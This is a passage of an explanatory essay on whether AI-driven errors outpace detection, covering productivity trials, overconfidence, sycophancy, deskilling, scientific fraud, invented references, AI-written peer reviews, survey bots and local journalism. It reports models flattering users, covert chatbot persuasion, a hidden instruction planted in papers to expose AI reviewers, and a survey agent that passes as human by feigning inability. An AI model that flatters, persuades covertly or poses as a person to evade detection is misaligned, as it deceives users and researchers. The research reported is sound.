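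### Fewer people willing to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original group 18 per cent less time with AI and the new group 4 per cent less. Both estimates are also consistent with a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. METR thinks that AI probably sped these programmers up, and by more than the figures suggest, because many of the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were missing from the experiment.

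More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks in which AI was not allowed. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the refusals.

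For example, suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 18.2, or by 52 per cent. If she leaves the tenth task out of the experiment because the coin toss might require her to do it without AI, the measured saving will be only 10 per cent.

The comparisons missing from METR's experiment probably hid a benefit, but missing comparisons could also hide a harm. People who have lost a lot of skill by relying on AI may be the least willing to work without it, and if they don't take part, the loss will look smaller than it is. Those who do take part may have used AI already, so they can't serve as an unexposed comparison group. If someone who has used AI every day for a year works without it for an afternoon, the result can show how hard it is to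 stop, but it can't show how well she would work if she had never used AI.

Surveys of productivity are cheaper than trials, but they rely on the same impressions that misled the programmers in 2025. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking this is because they knew about the 2025 trial and had learned to distrust their impressions, though they may also do a different kind of work. If so, people can learn to correct for the error, but METR's staff needed the results of a controlled trial to do it.

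### Confidence in wrong answers

People using AI also misjudge how many questions they have answered correctly. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people tried to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average they solved 13.0 but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of about 3,500 people had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, so ChatGPT seems to have helped the participants.

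Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* presents this error as an effect of AI, but its second experiment casts doubt on that. The experiment included 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who did not, and offered both groups a bonus for judging their scores accurately. ChatGPT users overrated their scores by 3.8 points and the others by 3.9. People also rated their confidence in each answer. When a right answer and a wrong answer from the same person were compared at random, the person was more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time with ChatGPT and 61 per cent without it. Participants were poor at spotting their own mistakes, and using ChatGPT did not change that. Those who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overrated themselves slightly more.

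There is stronger evidence that AI can create false confidence when its advice is bad. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so nobody could explain reliance on it as sensible use of a good tool.

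In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. A later experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. People without AI got 28 per cent of the questions right and had an average confidence of 30, while people with AI got 10 per cent right and had an average confidence of 76. This matches one prediction of the modest version of the argument about AI, that users will miss planted errors without becoming less confident.

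Financial stakes made people only slightly more careful. Some participants in the same experiment gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With these stakes, people who had access to AI consulted it somewhat less often and got 17 per cent of the questions right, but they still declined to answer only 2 per cent. At those rates they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people who faced the same stakes without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and people were just as reluctant to say that they did not know.

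These experiments used one narrow type of question and a fairly weak model. Leading models often answered most of the questions correctly, and the effect may be smaller or less harmful when the advice is usually right. With only six questions, participants also had little chance to learn that the AI was unreliable. However, Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from Shaw and Nave (2026), who varied an AI's accuracy without telling participants. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither rewards for accuracy nor time pressure eliminated this effect.

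### Flattery that users called objective

An AI's advice about a quarrel with a friend is harder to check than its answer about a film, which the user can watch, and the person asking for advice usually prefers one answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong, and gave them to 11 models. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

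The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified in half the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on how right they had been, and about 10 per cent lower on their willingness to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

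Participants showed little sign of noticing the flattery. They used words such as "objective" and "fair" to describe the flattering AI about as often as other participants did for the critical one.

An important weakness of the experiment is that it compared the flattering AI only with one instructed to find fault. Without a neutral adviser or a group that received no advice, it cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some users of the flattering AI may also have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues published a version of the study in *Science* in 2026, covering three experiments with 2,405 people. They also found that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship.

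Users' ratings could also hide flattery. They are supposed to show whether an answer was good, and AI companies train their models partly on them. If flattery raises the ratings, they are not an independent check on it, and training on them could make the models flatter people more.

### Skills that fade without notice

Even good advice may do harm if people lose the ability to work without it. A 2024 field experiment with high-school students by Bastani and colleagues gives this concern some support. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the students with ChatGPT did 48 per cent better in maths practice but 17 per cent worse than a comparison group in a later exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) adds that the students did not recognise this decline. Their practice scores may have misled them by improving while they were learning less. A version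 of the assistant that gave hints and withheld full answers prevented the loss.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies raised the same concern about experienced doctors. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can point out possible ones on the screen. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Budzyń and colleagues examined procedures that 19 doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

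A doctor could easily have missed such a change. Each did about 34 of these procedures on average in the second period, so a typical doctor would have found adenomas in about ten patients at the old rate and about eight at the new one. A difference of two patients over three months could be due to chance. The decline became visible only when researchers combined all the doctors' records, and those records cannot show whether any of the doctors suspected it.

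The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment because the study compared doctors with their own earlier results and had no group that carried on without AI. The patients may have been different in the second period. For example, if doctors used the software for patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining procedures would fall even if nobody had lost skill. The season or some other change at the centres could also have affected the rate.

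Randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. A doctor who always has the software may therefore do better overall despite losing some skill. That loss would matter most if the software failed, or if hospitals relied on the same doctors to judge whether it was working.

### Open and hidden persuasion

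In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People can be on their guard when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so hidden persuasion would be more likely to escape notice.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is good evidence that chatbots can't easily change people's politics without their knowledge. Small effects could still go undetected,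 because nobody would notice a 1-point shift in their own opinion, and a pollster without a comparison group could hardly distinguish it from the ordinary movement of public opinion.

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with an AI model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But Marcoccia and colleagues cite other studies in which AI persuaded people while conveying misinformation. Being persuaded may feel much the same whether the new belief is true or false.

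### Designs that make users think first

An AI system can also ask questions before it gives answers. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) studied 270 secondary-school students as they considered how a community should respond to climate change. A third of them worked with an AI assistant that pressed them for evidence, raised objections and refused to make the decision. Another third did the same investigation with printed questions instead of AI, and the rest had ordinary lessons. The AI group's reasoning improved most, and within that group, students who more often checked the assistant's claims against the sources improved more.

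The result is promising but tentative. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between classes or teachers could account for some of the gap. The AI group also received a briefing on how to check an AI's claims, which may have helped even without the assistant.

Maier and colleagues had 704 participants practise arithmetic with fractions, using an AI they could ask for full answers, and then take a test without it. Between exercises, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer, so someone who would otherwise have asked half the time would ask about a third of the time. It also raised the odds of a correct answer in the test by about half, which would turn a 50 per cent chance of success into 60 per cent.

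Other participants earned more points for using less help, but the researchers found no evidence that this changed their behaviour or test results. One explanation is that people relied on AI because they had not noticed what they were losing by it until they read the message. They may also have taken the message as a hint to stop asking. Either way, the message depended on a record of each person's requests, and AI companies hold most such records for real conversations.

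### From individuals to a society

Most of these experiments were short. The first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues took each participant about 42 minutes, and the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied were part of a 20-minute session. Short experiments may exaggerate the harm, because people can learn when to distrust AI and the models improve, but may also miss harm that builds up as people stop practising a skill.

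A longer experiment would still face Rose's problem of uniform exposure, because people assigned to work without AI would still read news, textbooks and search results that AI had helped to write. Suppose errors in this shared material lower everyone's accuracy by 10 points, and using AI personally lowers it by another 5. An experiment would find only the 5-point difference. Comparisons with planned AI-free groups would have the same problem unless researchers could also limit what members of those groups read.

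Experiments on individuals also leave out the people around them. Someone who accepts a wrong answer in a laboratory may have friends or colleagues who would correct it, unless they have consulted the same model. A society could therefore be better or worse at catching errors than the results for individuals suggest.

In several of these studies, the researchers detected an effect that participants did not notice in themselves. A society would miss the effect only if the researchers' instruments and judgment also failed. Marcoccia and colleagues came across a small example of how that might begin. Two of them had sorted participants' genuine answers from refusals by hand, and the team planned to validate the results with two leading AI models. Both models proved unreliable at the task, so the researchers kept the human coding. A team that had used only the models would have had no human coding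 to fall back on.

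## AI in scientific papers, peer review and surveys

Scientists checking one another's work rarely have an answer key like the one Marcoccia and colleagues had when they tested their two AI models, so they rely on weaker checks.

### How scientists catch errors

In *peer review*, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few other researchers, who advise whether to publish it. They usually read the paper without repeating the work, so they have to trust that the data are real. *Replication*, repeating a study to see whether the result recurs, is a stronger test, but it is slow and expensive, and cuts to research funding could make it rarer. Scientists whose results keep failing to replicate lose their colleagues' trust, which discourages carelessness. The difficulty of writing convincingly about an unfamiliar subject also used to keep some bad work out.

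AI removes most of the effort of writing a fluent paper. Reviewers therefore receive more papers and can no longer use clumsy writing as a quick sign of a poor one. Concern for reputation restrains fewer people if newcomers, who have no reputation to lose, can publish rapidly. Replication is the least affected, because fluent writing doesn't change whether a result can be reproduced, but a fixed number of replications covers a smaller share of the literature as it grows.

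### How much scientific writing involves AI

Estimating how many papers in a large collection involve AI is easier than determining whether a particular one does. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, adapted the method used to count excess deaths. In a set of 14 million biomedical abstracts, they used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual figure. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that at least 4.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts had passed through an AI model.

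Combining 222 rarer words raised the minimum to 11 per cent, and a separate group of ten common words gave the same figure. A new research topic is unlikely to explain the change, because the words that surged in 2024 were almost all stylistic, whereas those that surged during the Covid pandemic were mostly about the subject, such as "respiratory".

This method gives only a minimum, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the telltale words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true figure. Let β be the share of papers that involve AI, h the frequency of a word in purely human papers and a its frequency in AI-assisted ones. The observed frequency is then

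q = (1 − β)h + βa, so β = (q − h) / (a − h)

Nobody knows *a*, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, compared with an expected 33 per cent. The gap is 17 points, but the formula raises the minimum to 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 per cent. Holzwarth and her co-authors then chose a set of words so large that almost every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one. This brings *a* close to 1, so the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate of β.

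By this method, an estimated 89 per cent of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 involved AI somewhere in the text. The figure for abstracts alone was 68 per cent. For 2024 it was 31 per cent, about twice what studies based on simple gaps had found. Across 2025, the estimate was 37 per cent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent for those from other countries.

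An alternative approach measures *a* directly by having a model write sample abstracts. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used it to estimate that AI had modified up to 22 per cent of computer science papers by September 2024. The estimate depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies of the same computer science abstracts, with estimates of 18 and 35 per cent.

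Their estimate depends on h, which they project from 2018 to 2022. Since then, scientists may have picked up words that AI uses often from their reading, or started avoiding them so as not to look suspicious. The projection becomes less reliable every year, and new papers can't easily replace it as a baseline because so few are now written without AI.

None of these figures measures error. A Korean biologist who asks a model to correct her English is probably among the 89 per cent, and the corrections may improve her paper. A colleague who copies references from a model without checking them may publish a false one, which is careless but not fraudulent. A *paper mill*, a business that produces and sells fraudulent or worthless scientific papers, commits fraud whether or not it uses AI.

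### Good writing as a sign of good research

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They counted researchers as having adopted AI from their first abstract that showed statistical signs of it. Adopters then posted 36 per cent more papers than similar researchers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 53 per cent more on a biology site and 60 per cent more on a social science site.

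These figures may overstate AI's effect. Researchers post more abstracts in a productive year, which gives the software more chances to detect AI, so a burst of papers could cause the apparent adoption as well as result from it. Kusumegi and his co-authors acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have proved causation.

They also scored the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. One alternative explanation is that reviewers recognised and disliked AI's style, in which case the lower scores might be weak evidence about the quality of the research.

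If the reversal reflects quality, an editor who still treats elaborate prose as a sign of care will make worse choices than one who ignores it. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on famous names and institutions instead, which would put unknown researchers at a disadvantage. They also found a benefit to knowledge. After adopting AI, researchers cited newer works and, on two of the three sites, more books. The data end in June 2024, so they predate models that can carry out much of a research project.

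### Fraud and formulaic papers

Organised scientific fraud was growing well before ChatGPT. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) traced 2,213 papers that shared images with one another, which implies that the studies did not happen as described. Almost four-fifths came out between 2016 and 2020. Journals had retracted only 34 per cent of the papers.

Some editors seem to have helped. Richardson and his co-authors identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* with suspicious records, who had handled 1.3 per cent of the journal's articles but 30 per cent of those it later retracted. These failures of peer review did not involve AI.

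Richardson and colleagues also found that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and the literature as a whole every 15 years. If those rates continued for six years, suspected paper-mill products would grow 16-fold and retractions about 3.5-fold. But investigators have been searching harder, and Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently been discovered, so better detection may explain some or all of the increase.

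AI may have had more influence on papers that are formulaic but not necessarily fraudulent. Anyone can download the data from NHANES, a large US government health survey. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) counted papers that used the data to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single condition, such as depression. It found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024.

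If a researcher tests 100 factors that have nothing to do with depression, about five will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. A team that ran all the tests could correct for this, but separate papers that each report one link with depression do not. When Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to 28 published links, only 13 remained significant. That number is debatable, because nobody knows how many other links researchers tested without publishing.

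The timing is consistent with a large role for AI but doesn't prove it. The rise began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Software that automatically downloads and analyses NHANES data also made these papers easier to produce.

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, looked for papers that repeated an NHANES analysis someone else had already published. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. To find out whether AI could produce such duplicates, the researchers had models rewrite three published studies with slightly altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no single source that matched more than 5 per cent of the text, so it would not have flagged any of them. Paper mills could therefore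 produce duplicates this way, though the test does not show whether they do.

Researchers can overlook a correction when other papers repeat the error. In one thorough analysis of the NHANES data, the link between vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the link and had about 15 times as many citations. Someone who judged the evidence by counting papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion.

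### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist. These references are useful for measuring error because checking them takes no expertise in the subject. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to trace 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some were untraceable even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 per cent of references in biomedical journal papers, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on the social science site. The researchers estimated about 147,000 invented references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

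A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao's team did. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* study identified a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao's rate implies about one invented reference for every seven biomedical papers in August 2025. Much of this gap is probably due to the methods, since the *Lancet* team counted only references it had identified as fabricated, while Zhao's team estimated a total without deciding which references were false. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise.

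Invented references also appear in computer science conference papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two probably invented references in about one in twenty papers from the 2025 meetings of USENIX Security and the large AI conference NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent meeting. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 invented references in 14 papers, but the number at the field's largest conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

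An invented reference shows that nobody checked that line of the paper, and other parts may have gone unchecked too. The paper's results could still be correct. The organisers of NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that an author might have given a model part of a genuine reference and asked it to format the rest.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85 per cent of the invented references remained after peer review. Senior authors on arXiv papers with non-existent references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, but their output had caught up by 2025. This fits the concern that AI helps people with little reputation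 at stake to publish quickly, though most newcomers who use it may be careful.

### Reviews written by AI

Peer reviewers also use AI. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* reports that the software company Pangram screened all 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference and judged that AI had written 21 per cent of them entirely. More than half showed some use of AI, which the conference allowed for polishing text. Pangram sells detection software and benefits from such findings, but in a similar test of reviews from 2022, it mistook no human review for one written wholly by AI. Reviewers for the 2026 conference had an average of two weeks to assess five papers each. This load was much heavier than in the past and may be one reason they turned to AI.

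The organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, caught reviewers using AI by hiding an instruction in each paper (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The instruction, invisible to a human reader, told any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by accident. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had explicitly agreed not to use AI. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by these reviewers.

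The ICML figure is much lower than the ICLR one partly because it counts only reviewers who broke a promise. The trick was also public knowledge for most of the reviewing period, and a reviewer could defeat it by deleting a phrase. Neither figure measures whether AI-written reviews are worse. To find out, organisers could plant errors in some papers and compare how many each type of review mentions.

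Papers that are mostly AI-written have also become more common. NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram's AI-text detector on its track for position papers, which argue for an opinion. The detector flagged every passage as AI-written in 28 per cent of the papers in 2026, up from 8 per cent in 2025. It flagged none of the 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022. NeurIPS rejected 18 per cent of the submissions to the track under a rule that people must do most of the writing.

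If an author, a reviewer and an editor all consult the same model, they may all miss the same mistake, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Surveys that AI can answer

Researchers use surveys of what people think and do to study AI's effects. If AI systems fill in the answers, the suspected cause of harm contaminates the measurement, as lead did in the laboratories.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that can complete surveys while passing as a person. It takes on an invented identity and keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks, which survey companies use to exclude careless people and simple bots. Other questions are designed to expose machines by asking for something that a model can do easily and a person can't, and the agent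 got past these by pretending to be unable to answer. It could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

Suppose 30 per cent of people would say that AI has weakened their memory, but AI agents that always deny it supply a tenth of a survey's responses. The survey result will be 27 per cent. If agents supply half the responses, it will be 15 per cent, and the problem will seem to shrink as AI spreads. Agents that guess the researcher's hypothesis could instead exaggerate the harm. Online experiments are also vulnerable, because a group meant to work without AI can't serve as an unexposed comparison if some of its members are AI agents or secretly consult one.

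AI agents do not yet seem to be widespread in online survey data, according to an analysis described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Two of the researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and a third used to advise it. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online surveys and was not involved, called the work rigorous but said that coordinated fraud by people was part of a broader problem. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who also have ties to Prolific, argue that Westwood overstated the threat from AI, though they agree that contamination of surveys is real and substantial. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

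Finding few AI agents among survey respondents is only partly reassuring, because an agent that passes as a person may also go undetected. Researchers could measure how many they miss by planting known agents in a survey.

Real survey participants already commonly use AI to answer questions. In a survey for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34 per cent of participants from an online platform said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. The researchers also found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than human answers written before ChatGPT's release, especially about social groups. A survey with many model-written answers could therefore hide prejudice or disagreement.

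Survey response rates were falling before AI agents could pose as respondents. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018. Low response rates were one reason researchers moved to cheaper online panels, which AI agents can infiltrate more easily than telephone or in-person surveys.

### AI as an error finder

Software can also find errors that reviewers miss. Russinovich and colleagues built a program that looks up every reference in a paper and searches the web for those it can't find. Scanning a whole conference with it cost about 4 cents a paper. At that price, checking all 2.5 million papers in Zhao's study would cost around $100,000.

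In 2026 the ACL, the main society for research on computers and human language, ran an automated check on papers already accepted to its annual conference. Experts reviewed everything the software flagged and confirmed that more than 100 papers cited works that did not exist. The organisers withdrew those papers, and the authors had to resubmit them. The false references had passed peer review but did not reach the published record.

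Human reviewers remain important because automated checks raise many false alarms. In the computing education study, researchers examined 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm only 30 as fabricated. A journal that rejected papers based only on automated checks would punish many authors for misspelling a reference's title.

Checks for statistical errors are older than ChatGPT. Many psychology papers report a test result together with its *p-value*, the chance of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The p-value can be calculated from the test result, so a program can recalculate it and look for a mismatch. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) did this in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, using statcheck, a program that follows fixed rules and doesn't use AI. Half of the papers they could check contained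 at least one inconsistent p-value, and in one paper in eight the error might have changed the conclusion. People had written all of these papers, and all had passed peer review, so statistical errors were already common in published research before AI.

AI has also improved the search for duplicated images, which can reveal fabricated experiments. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David checked hundreds of papers from one journal by eye, then ran them through an AI tool. *Nature* reported that the software found almost all of the 63 suspect papers he had identified, plus 41 he had missed, and worked two to three times as fast as he did.

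These tools detect carelessness better than deliberate deception. A forger who invents a whole dataset can make the arithmetic consistent, and one who generates a new image for every paper leaves no duplicates. If paper mills switch from copying images to generating them, the number of duplicates will fall even if fraud is increasing. Investigators who relied on that number would then wrongly conclude that fraud was falling, which is the mistake described in the model of declining reports.

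### Proof checkers in mathematics

Mathematicians have a better instrument, the *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The author has to write the proof in a formal language, and the result doesn't depend on elegant prose, a famous name, or whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

The classification of finite simple groups shows why mathematicians might want such a program. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Scientific American puts the full proof at some 15,000 pages, spread across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Hardly anyone could check all of it, and Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, discuss how the project depended on trust and consensus among mathematicians.

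In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one of the main steps towards the classification of finite simple groups. AI systems can now write proofs of this kind too. Mathematicians don't have to trust the AI, because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, so people still have to read the definitions and the final theorem. That is far less work than checking every step by hand.

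In most sciences, no program can verify a paper's findings from the paper alone. A program can't establish from a biology paper, for example, that the mice existed or that the researchers reported every experiment they ran. AI research is partly checkable because a computer can rerun many experiments, but people still have to describe the results honestly.

### Whether errors are growing faster than the means to catch them

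Whether detection can keep up with AI-generated errors in papers depends on the type of error. Until at least early 2026, invented references increased faster than journals and conferences caught them. Tools that catch them now exist and cost a few cents to use, so the main obstacle is that many publishers have not adopted them. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch false steps however quickly AI produces them, but only in proofs that someone has formalised. The outlook is much worse for fabricated data and misleading analyses, because AI makes them easier to produce and no program can reliably expose them.

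The existing studies can't settle the question for science as a whole. Most count the errors that someone found, and that number depends on how hard people searched. A better test would be to take a random sample of papers from each year since about 2015, check their references, statistics and images with the same tools, and try to replicate some of the results. This would show how often published papers are wrong, and a sample of rejected manuscripts would help show how much journals had caught.

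Estimating how many serious errors get published requires both the error rate in submitted papers and the share of errors that reviewers catch. If errors rose from 10 to 20 per 100 submissions while the share caught rose from 50 to 80 per cent, uncaught errors would fall from 5 to 4 per 100, even though scientists were making twice as many. This assumes that journals publish every paper in which reviewers catch no serious error. If reviewers still caught only half, 10 errors per 100 submissions would be published. Organisers could estimate the share caught by repeating the test with planted errors every year.

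## Journalism: what happens when reporters disappear

Local reporters look for misconduct that officials and companies would never submit to a reviewer. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness*, describe what happened without them in Bell, a suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 people. Its town manager, Robert Rizzo, started on $72,000 a year in 1993 and was earning $787,637 by 2010. Residents had long wondered how their officials could live so well, and many tried to interest the media. But Bell's own newspaper had shut in the late 1990s, and the big Los Angeles papers could barely cover the suburbs. In July 2010 *Los Angeles Times* reporters investigated the town's salaries. Two months later the district attorney charged eight officials, alleging they had stolen $5.5 million of public money.

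The evidence had existed for years. Residents could see that Rizzo was rich, and the town had a payroll, but nobody had connected the two and published the result. Doing so takes time and often a legal fight over documents. *Dark deserts* (Posner, Ferdman and Cuillier, 2025) reports that the United States has lost 3,300 newspapers and 45,000 journalists since 2005, about 60 per cent of the news workforce. The remaining newsrooms are less likely to request public records or sue for them.

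Local papers don't always expose local harms. Gao and his co-authors also mention a town where the chemical company DuPont was by far the largest employer and the local media played down an environmental disaster involving C8, a chemical related to PFOS.

### What newspaper closures reveal

Bell might be an unusual case. To find out whether newspapers generally make a difference, researchers compare places that lost one with similar places that did not. Suppose some cost rises by 10 points in a county after its paper closes, and by 4 points over the same years in a similar county that kept its paper. The estimated effect of the closure is 6 points, assuming the two counties would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

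Gao and colleagues applied this method to 204 closures in US counties between 1996 and 2015. Local governments borrow by selling bonds, and lenders demand more interest from governments they trust less. Three years or more after a closure, the interest rate on new bonds was 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect is small, adding roughly $360,000 to the cost of an average $65 million issue. The paper's better-known figure of $650,000 is based on an increase of ten basis points.

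A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders. Gao and colleagues therefore compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that had its own paper, and still found a difference of 7.3 basis points. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took revenue from newspapers for reasons largely unrelated to local governments' finances. Closures that followed its arrival raised interest rates by 4 to 6 basis points. This test is imperfect because Craigslist presumably also forced surviving papers to cut staff.

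Another weakness is that about half the papers that dropped out of the data had only cut back to fewer than four days a week, not closed. Lenders might also charge more simply because they know less about a county, even if its government is no worse. But county deficits and the number of government employees per resident also grew after closures, so some governments probably became less efficient.

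Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness*, found that after a local newspaper closed, industrial plants in the county increased their toxic emissions by 10 per cent relative to plants the same firms owned elsewhere. The plants emitted more toxic chemicals per unit produced, rather than producing more goods. Because the study compared plants within the same firm, a change in company policy is an unlikely explanation.

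The emissions data may be less reliable than the comparison. US studies usually use the federal Toxics Release Inventory. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* notes that the inventory relies on information from the companies themselves. If plants also under-report more when nobody is watching, the true increase was larger than 10 per cent.

### When corruption charges are misleading

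Corruption is harder to study because a criminal charge requires someone to discover the crime. If the loss of a newspaper made crimes much harder to discover, charges could fall while corruption rose, as in the model of declining reports.

Matherly and Greenwood (2023), in *No News is Bad News*, examined federal corruption charges from 1996 to 2018 in US court districts where 65 major daily papers closed. After a closure, charges rose by 6.8 per cent and cases by 7.3 per cent. Matherly and Greenwood acknowledge that they could not have interpreted a fall, because it could have meant less crime or less detection. Since charges rose, they argue, any loss of detection would mean that they had underestimated the increase in corruption. For example, if the share of crimes that led to charges fell by a tenth, corruption would have risen by about 19 per cent.

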